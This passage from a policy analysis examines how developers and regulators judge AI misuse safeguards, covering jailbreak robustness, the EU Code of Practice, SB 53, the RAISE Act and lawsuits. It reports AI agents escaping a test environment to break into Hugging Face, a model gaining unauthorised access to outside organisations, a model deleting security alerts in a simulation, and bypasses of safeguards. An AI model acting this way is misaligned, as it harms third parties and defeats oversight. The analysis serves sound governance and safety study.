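The Institute attributes the differences between systems mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that data removal, the defence Moonshot tried, was effective in a test on models of proteins, but that further training could undo the benefit.

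The same page announces a February 2026 method that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such tools make expert hours a less reliable measure, because an attacker can replace some of them with computing power.

Cost may be a better measure in that case. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions. It found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than a hundredth as much to break. But $14,000 is less than half the $30,000 limit that Clymer and colleagues assume for a novice, so the test doesn't rule out an attack by such a person.

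GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* argues that there is still no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work. It recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, with separate figures for different biological risks and for harmless requests that the safeguards block. Separate figures would make it harder for a company to hide a weakness in an average, as xAI's limit allowed.

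### Whether a tester can stop a release

Neither institute's findings can block a release under these arrangements. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Its testers share their results with the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back, according to News Times. When the Institute began testing, techUK (2024) reported that the Institute didn't intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe".

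This caution is reasonable because a government label could give companies an excuse to stop looking for problems, and the Institute might hesitate to criticise a model it had already approved. Companies might also offer less access if they expected the testers to veto their products. The voluntary arrangement gave the Institute access to confidential safeguards and led to repairs.

The Institute's trends report doesn't name the systems in its jailbreak comparisons, so outsiders can't tell which company's model took ten minutes to jailbreak or whether the company released it anyway. The Institute may have valid security reasons to withhold attack details, but those reasons don't explain why it couldn't publish how long each model took to jailbreak once the developer had fixed the problem.

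A company could give the testers' findings more weight by committing in its policy not to release a model if the Institute found a universal jailbreak within a set time, such as 40 hours. None of the five company policies contains such a rule, though the EU Code of Practice requires some outside evaluation. Governments can also intervene after release. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an alleged jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch.

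## The EU Code of Practice: acceptance criteria backed by fines

The European Union, unlike the British and American testing institutes, can fine a developer that does too little about the dangers of its models. Its AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later.

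The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) spells out the duties, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its Safety and Security chapter, which covers misuse. Each company writes its own criterion for sufficient safeguards, since the chapter doesn't set one, and must justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

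### How a company decides that a risk is acceptable

Every signatory must consider four risks: CBRN weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. For each risk, the signatory defines "appropriate systemic risk tiers" based on what a model can do. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the company's model has not reached. They work like the capability thresholds in company policies.

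METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a measurable tier might look like. A model reaches its cyber tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR wrote the example for an imaginary developer, so its November 2025 comparison of the August and November drafts shows how its own example changed, not how real companies' frameworks differ.

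The August draft warned that the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers and that the safeguards METR paired with them "may not actually be sufficient". In November, METR added that it didn't believe the example reduced risks to acceptable levels. This suggests that a company could follow the Code's structure closely and still have weak safeguards. The example doesn't prove that a compliant framework can be unsafe, though, because METR said that it might not fully comply with the Code and that it fell short of the state of the art, which the Code requires.

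A tier identifies a dangerous model. The company must also describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify how this "ensures" that the risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't require measurements for this step. A company has to measure whether its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but it can then argue in words that its classifiers make the remaining risk acceptable. It may express its estimate of the risk as a number or as a label like "moderate". The Code could therefore still allow Google's "acceptable level" and the "overall judgment" that replaced xAI's numerical limit.

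The Code doesn't fix a baseline either. Its description of CBRN risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", but a company could measure that change against the tools available in 2021 or against last month's models. Using last month's models as the baseline would allow risk creep.

The company must then add a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin has to allow for mistakes in testing, for later improvements in the model, and for safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". If red-teamers needed 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, a company might assume that some attackers will need only 20. The Code doesn't specify the margin's size, but it requires one for the safeguards as well as for the model's abilities. OpenAI's compliance framework gives an example of a margin only for abilities.

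Signatories may "only proceed" if "the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable", and the company itself makes that determination. The rule covers development and use as well as release, so it is broader than most of the companies' own rules on misuse. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must improve its safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It must also restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary".

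The Code doesn't specify who in the company makes this decision. In its preferred arrangement, a board committee oversees risk management and at least one executive monitors risk without also running research or products. A company that adopts this arrangement, where it suits the risks, is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly. Its chief executive could still make the final decision on a release.

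### Testing safeguards under attack

The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaking and retraining as examples. What counts as sufficient depends partly on how the company releases the model. If it publishes the weights, it has to consider people who will retrain the model to undo its refusals. Moonshot's published test of Kimi K3.1 Pro would not show whether the model's safeguards withstand such retraining.

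The tests must be as broad and deep as the company's argument requires. A company that says its model is too weak to help with a weapon can test the safeguards lightly, but one that admits the model could help and relies on a classifier to block the answers has to attack that classifier thoroughly. This rule is sensible because it requires the most evidence where a mistake would matter most. A company that relied mainly on attacks against an older classifier, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 before the Code existed, might struggle to satisfy it.

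Testers must use at least state-of-the-art methods. They must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has already got around them, and how likely they are to become less effective.

None of this sets a pass mark, so two companies with the same test results could reach opposite conclusions, as they could under NIST's guidance.

### When outsiders must test the model

Before release, both the company's own staff and "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" must test the model for each systemic risk. None of the five company policies requires external testing as firmly.

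One of the Code's two exceptions lets a company skip outside testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on any relevant benchmark, create no materially different route to harm, and have no known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk. This could exempt a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but probably not a model that advances the frontier.

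The exception is somewhat loose. A model that was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's process, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Companies may also disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that don't materially increase the risk. If each new model became the reference for the next, small increases in risk could add up, and the Code doesn't clearly prevent this.

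The other exception applies if the company searches early for qualified evaluators, such as through a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint any. The company must then account for the missing evidence when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it could benefit from a shortage of evaluators.

The Code requires companies to give outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. Where appropriate, this includes access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra about 16 business days before its release. That isn't necessarily a breach, because the 20-day figure is only an example and other evaluators may have had longer, but it illustrates how quickly companies now move from testing to launch.

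For misuse, the most important ambiguity in the rules on evaluators may be whether outsiders must attack the safeguards. The rules on outside testing refer to an appendix that covers both dangerous abilities and the effectiveness of safeguards. A company might hire one firm to test its model on virology, leave all the jailbreaking to its own staff, and say that it had complied. The AI Office could reply that the appendix requires both kinds of test.

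After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, for example by closing their accounts for finding a jailbreak. It also can't ordinarily delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Anthropic, by contrast, could have vetoed METR's review of its August risk report.

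The Code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. It also mentions suitable conflict-of-interest policies, but doesn't specify whether these should cover friendships, which critics of METR worry about. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It put a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, and published its response in October.

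### What the AI Office receives

The AI Office receives much more than the public does. A signatory must give the office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of approving it. It must also provide a Model Report by the time it releases a model, and may redact the report only where national security law requires.

The report must include a detailed justification for accepting the risk, the size of the safety margins, and a description of how the company reached its decision. It must give the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, and compare the risk with and without safeguards. The company must also describe the limitations of its safeguards and attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office could use this material to check the company's claim that the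 risk is acceptable, which readers of most published system cards have to take on trust.

But the company can submit the report on launch day, and the Code doesn't require the AI Office's approval before release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim report containing the justification, but the public could be using the model for three weeks before officials see the detailed test results.

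Like OpenAI's compliance framework, the Code requires a list of "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, the company must update its report "within a reasonable amount of time" and reassess the risk. It might still find the risk acceptable, but it could no longer rely on the original argument. However, the company chooses the conditions and could make them vague.

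Companies must also report serious incidents. The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, and it depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---:|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

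These deadlines are clear enough for a regulator to enforce, but they mostly concern harm that has already happened, so a safeguard failure that harms no one may not trigger them. For example, Anthropic discovered that its classifiers had been off for eleven months on some platforms. This lapse probably wouldn't have counted as a serious incident, since staff found no clearly concerning misuse. It could have required an updated Model Report if the original justification assumed that the classifiers were running.

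The public gets only summaries of frameworks and Model Reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

### Who signed

The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

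Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). Moonshot isn't on the Commission's list of signatories either.

Refusing to sign doesn't remove the legal duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't adhere to the Code has to "demonstrate compliance through other means". Meta could point to its own framework and preparedness reports, but it would have to persuade the Commission that these satisfy the Act. It would also lack the legal certainty that signatories receive, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

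Companies have longer, until 2 August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Claude Opus 4 is one of these models.

### Inspections, market restrictions and fines

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

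The percentage sets the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the €15 million maximum is 30% of turnover, so a small developer could face a much heavier fine relative to its size. The Commission may impose far less than these maximums.

Losing access to the European market might be a stronger threat to a large developer than the fine. It would also do more to prevent misuse, because a company can pay a fine and leave its safeguards unchanged. But people elsewhere could still use the same model to plan attacks on Europeans.

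### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it demanded information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the requests also covered "external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

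The best-known requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

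By 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January.

The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped test agent as a product the company had put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also quotes an unnamed Commission official, who accepted that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act "in the testing phase"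 but thought the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The Code partly supports the Commission, since signatories recognise that they should manage risks during development "before and after" release. Under Commission guidelines, which METR quotes in its example framework, a model's life also begins with its main training run. But a voluntary code and the Commission's own guidelines can't override an exemption in the Act. The Commission would have a stronger case if the company later released the model, or another version from the same training run, because the guidelines count both as part of the same model's life.

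The dispute matters less for safeguards against misuse. A company may test them before release, but it has to justify them in its Model Report when the model goes on sale, and by then the research exemption no longer applies. Both incidents also concerned what models did on their own initiative, so even a large fine for the Hugging Face break-in would reveal little about how strong the Commission thinks a biology classifier should be.

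### Could the Commission reject a company's criterion?

The Commission would find it easier to punish a company for breaking its own rules. Suppose a company's framework forbids release if outside experts find a universal jailbreak in under 40 hours. They find one in 12 hours, and the company releases the model anyway. The Commission would need only the framework, the test report and the release date.

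Suppose the framework sets the limit at one hour, and the company meets it, hires outside evaluators and files every report on time. The Commission could still object, because the Code requires "appropriate" criteria, which it defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The company also has to justify its claim that the criterion ensures acceptable risk, which would be difficult if an expert could break the safeguards within a few hours. Following the Code isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, and signatories accept that the Code should be read in light of its purpose.

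The Commission can therefore probably reject a company's criterion as well as penalize the company for failing to follow it, but it is hard to know which criteria it would reject. A limit of one hour seems indefensible for a model that could help novices make a pathogen. If the company chose 40 hours and the Commission preferred 100, the company could reply that it fixes jailbreaks within a day, that few people attempt such attacks, and that no law or standard mentions 100 hours. The Code's principle of proportionality would support the company's position, and its precautionary principle would support the Commission's.

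Industry practice could also make weak criteria harder for the Commission to reject. The Code defines "best practice" as what developers of these models accept among themselves. If all of them use phrases like "acceptable level", a company can argue that its criterion is normal. The Commission could answer that frameworks must be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice, and cite Clymer and colleagues' method of comparing expected harm with a preset limit. The company might reply that this method is a toy model with uncertain parameters and isn't yet a standard.

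The Commission may be able to avoid this argument by checking the facts behind a company's case. If a company states in its Model Report that universal jailbreaks take 50 hours to find, and the Commission's testers find one in three hours, the justification fails whatever the right limit is. To check such claims, the AI Office would need to have or hire testers as good as Britain's. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the results of evaluations.

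## California, New York and the White House accord: holding companies to their own words

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets the state fine large AI developers for breaking their own safety policies. It doesn't let the state reject a policy as too weak, a power the European Commission probably has. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments, most recently a White House accord with leading developers.

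### Who and what SB 53 covers

Most of the duties apply to a "large frontier developer", according to the unofficial copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). This is a company that has used, or started using, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

Computing power is fairly easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. With more efficient training, a model built with 9 × 10^25 operations could be better at biology than an older one above the limit, yet the law wouldn't cover the newer model. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature has to make any change.

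The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts. The law excludes information that people could already find in a similar form, unless the other source is also an AI model of this general kind. A developer therefore can't dismiss a risk because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer, although Google's policy allows that argument.

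The law counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This may exclude attacks that a criminal directs using a model to write the exploits, although this is one of the main kinds of misuse that companies' own policies cover.

### A duty to follow a policy of one's own choosing

A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include setting capability thresholds, applying safeguards, reviewing before deployment whether those safeguards are adequate, and using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.

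None of this sets a criterion for when safeguards are sufficient. A company could describe its approach by writing that its chief executive decides whether safeguards are adequate after consulting experts "as needed". *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that developers must state "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company might comply by disclosing that it uses no outside assessors. Lawmakers had earlier removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

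But the company must also "implement" and "comply with" what it publishes. Suppose one company promises not to release a model that answers 5% or more of a fixed set of questions about pathogens, while another promises to keep the risk "acceptable". Both then release models that answer 8% of those questions. California could fine the first company fairly easily but would struggle to show that the second had broken its promise, even though the two models are equally easy to misuse.

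The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague policies. xAI dropped its 5% limit six months after rewriting its policy to comply with SB 53, though there is no evidence that the law was the reason.

xAI's new framework doesn't explain the change, which could be a problem for the company. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If xAI published no justification elsewhere, and a court considered the removal of the limit material, the company broke this rule. The justification doesn't have to be convincing, however, so a company can weaken its criterion as long as it explains why. It might also be able to release a model under the weaker criterion before the 30 days are up.

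OpenAI's framework may leave the state with little to enforce. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue, as their title puts it, that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. That seems too strong, because the company promises not to deploy High models without sufficient safeguards, but OpenAI itself judges what is sufficient.

Companies may also be able to choose which of their promises become legally binding. OpenAI, for example, now has two frameworks. If a company put a strict limit in a voluntary policy and a looser one in the document it published for SB 53, it could argue that the law enforces only the looser one.

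### False statements, penalties and informants

By the time it deploys a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. Publishing late, as xAI did with Grok 4's model card, would now be a violation for any model above the computing threshold.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether the company follows its framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption matters for safeguards because companies often have to rely on uncertain evidence. A company that honestly reports finding no universal jailbreak after 1,000 hours of red-teaming hasn't lied if someone finds one the next day. The same claim would be much harder to defend if its staff had found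 three and the company left them out.

Companies may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must keep the full versions for five years. The full versions could help the state in an investigation, though the law doesn't require companies to hand them over routinely.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on severity and is at most $1 million per violation. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, and the EU's maximum fine would be hundreds of times as large. The penalties section doesn't mention court orders to withdraw a model.

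The Attorney General first has to learn of a violation. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI's classifier missed its unpublished target, but an employee could. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report their company to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law. Lawmakers removed protection for contractors from the bill, so it doesn't cover the outsiders whom companies often hire to attack their safeguards.

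Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most types of reportable incident involve actual harm. One exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A universal jailbreak that nobody had used for an attack would probably not qualify, even if it were easy to find.

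### The release standard New York removed

New York's original law did set a criterion for release. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The developer also had to use "appropriate safeguards" to prevent such a risk.

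The law set no numerical threshold for an "unreasonable" risk, so the state and a developer could have disagreed over whether a jailbreak that takes ten hours to find creates one. But a court could have rejected a company's criterion even if the company had followed it faithfully. The law also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, which would have helped a court judge whether a safeguard worked.

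Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended law closely follows California's in many respects. It no longer bans unreasonably risky releases or requires developers to keep repeatable test records.

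| | SB 53 | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for safeguards at release | The company's own | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | The company's own |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |
| Court orders among the listed remedies | No | Yes | No |
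| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

As in California, only the state can sue under New York's law. The two laws now have the same standard for release, except that a large developer must file a statement of its ownership and contact details before it can operate a frontier model in New York. The statement doesn't have to show that the model is safe.

The amended law is somewhat stricter about disclosure than California's. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's law doesn't require detail. New York could argue that "we keep risk at an acceptable level" isn't a detailed description of how a company reviews its safeguards. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also add reporting and publication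 requirements. The office might be able to make OpenAI disclose its safeguard targets, but it doesn't clearly have the power to set them.

New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced in May 2026, would go further. It would require the office to write minimum standards for company frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". This would restore something like the deleted criterion, with a regulator to define it. Another New York State Senate bill, also titled *An act to amend the general business law*, concerns outside verifiers who would check whether a developer follows its own framework.

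### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the law by not putting in place the safeguards its Preparedness Framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

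The missing safeguards concerned misalignment rather than misuse. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and its framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of such models, meaning wide use inside OpenAI. The safeguards it requires for public release are against misuse. The allegation therefore depends partly on how OpenAI's staff were using the model, and the release alone doesn't prove a breach.

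OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy. The framework's description of the risk partly supports this, because it says a model could get around OpenAI's controls if it had High cybersecurity skills "in conjunction with" such autonomy. But the requirement, in the next column of the table, doesn't repeat that condition.

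Both readings are defensible. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis written before the dispute, says the requirement "probably" applies to any model with High cybersecurity capability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. But the requirement appears in a column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which supports OpenAI's reading because it suggests that a safeguard applies only where the matching risk exists.

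OpenAI's claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy is harder to defend. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those in a serious cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI told Nolan that the model hadn't shown this ability in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts agreed. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test.

Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) said the company could not rule out that the model could automate cyber operations from start to finish. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks at least once in 16 tries, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI took this as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulation, the model set off alarms, found a key in a log, and used it to delete the alerts.

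Some evidence favoured OpenAI. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI handled uncertainty inconsistently. It treated the model as High because it couldn't rule out dangerous hacking skills, then used the lack of proof that the model could act autonomously as a reason not to add safeguards. Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage, warned that its results may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model can't do.

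The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling appears to have settled the matter. If a case went to court, a judge could decide what the framework means, whereas under the voluntary arrangement OpenAI could insist on its own reading. The law's good-faith exception could protect OpenAI's public statement that it had complied, but it does not cover failing to follow a framework.

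Even a victory for the Midas Project would have shown only that OpenAI left out a required safeguard. A case about whether the safeguards against misuse were good enough would be much harder to win. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had found that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, based on an internal report that OpenAI published only in summary. Logged-in users got the model's advanced hacking abilities by default, subject to monitoring, and those who often used the riskiest ones had to verify their identity. The framework has no published limit that a critic could use to prove this was too permissive.

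### California's suit against OpenAI

California's first major case against OpenAI over these dangers relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over the break-in at Hugging Face. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint also accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, failing to monitor its experiments adequately, and misleading the public about its safety practices. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

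The state sued under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. Xinhua's account of the claims mentions neither SB 53 nor a specific breach of the Preparedness Framework. The allegation of deception concerns OpenAI's promises about safety and security in general. Those could include promises in the framework, and breaking SB 53 could in principle count as an "unlawful" practice, but the case doesn't appear to depend on either.

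One possible reason is that SB 53 fits the incident badly. The attackers got into five customer datasets, which is far from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The older laws also offer more remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a violation, each defendant could owe $250 million.

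According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the incident, and to its stronger safeguards.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. This may be the complaint's most useful allegation for judging safety policies. If it is true, outsiders who relied on OpenAI's publications knew of only about a third of the incidents. Investigators with the power to demand documents could find similar gaps in what a company publishes about jailbreaks.

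Like the EU's inquiries, the suit isn't about misuse, but the ban on "unfair" practices might let California challenge weak safeguards even when a company has followed its own policy. SB 53 doesn't allow that. The state would have to persuade a court that releasing a model with such safeguards was unfair to the public, and the court would have no published figure for how strong safeguards must be.

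### The White House accord

At the federal level, companies have so far made voluntary commitments, signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

On 3 December, the White House announced that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Minimum standards for their internal controls, which the auditors might apply, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

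Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to make sure that its staff and systems follow its rules. An auditor would presumably check that these procedures exist and work. For example, an auditor who compared a list of Anthropic's platforms with a list of where its biology classifiers were running might have discovered within days that the classifiers were off on some platforms, which took the company eleven months to discover.

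An auditor could confirm that a classifier was running everywhere without learning whether a novice could get past it. To judge that, the auditor would have to attack the classifier or examine the results of other people's attacks. The auditor would also need a threshold for how much resistance is enough, which standards for internal controls may not include.

The companies also choose and presumably pay their auditors, who may hesitate to write a harsh report for fear of losing a client. Financial auditors face the same conflict of interest, but they work under professional rules and can lose their licences. How well the accord handles this conflict will depend on who is allowed to audit and who sees the findings.

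Because the accord is voluntary, a company that missed a deadline would face no fine under it. But state law could indirectly make some of the accord's promises binding. If a company wrote the audits into its SB 53 framework and then skipped them, California could sue. SB 53 also requires companies to describe how they incorporate national standards, which might include the new standards for internal controls, but a company could describe its approach without adopting those standards in full.

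### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Congress could replace these arrangements with a national law. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

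The government would find this test difficult to meet in a case about misuse safeguards. Suppose government experts find a universal jailbreak for a model's biology safeguards in one hour. They could show that the safeguards are weak, but a novice might need months to make a weapon, and the government might not know of anyone who was trying. A judge could reasonably conclude that the risk was serious but not imminent. Most company policies instead put the burden on the developer, which has to conclude that its safeguards are sufficient before it releases a dangerous model.

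One argument for involving a court is that officials could otherwise block a model on weak evidence or for political reasons, and the developer would have little chance to reply. But the court could apply a lower standard, such as whether the developer had failed to show that its safeguards were adequate.

Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill before Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so the new wording could affect whether California can still fine a company for breaking its own safety policy.

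## Claude Fable 5: a sufficiency decision reopened after release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after deciding that its safeguards against misuse for hacking were sufficient. On 12 June, after Amazon reported bypassing these safeguards, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model without going to court, which led Anthropic to shut it down for everyone. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July with a new classifier.

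Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5's safeguards kept the same abilities from the public.

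According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards before the launch, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

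### The order of 12 June

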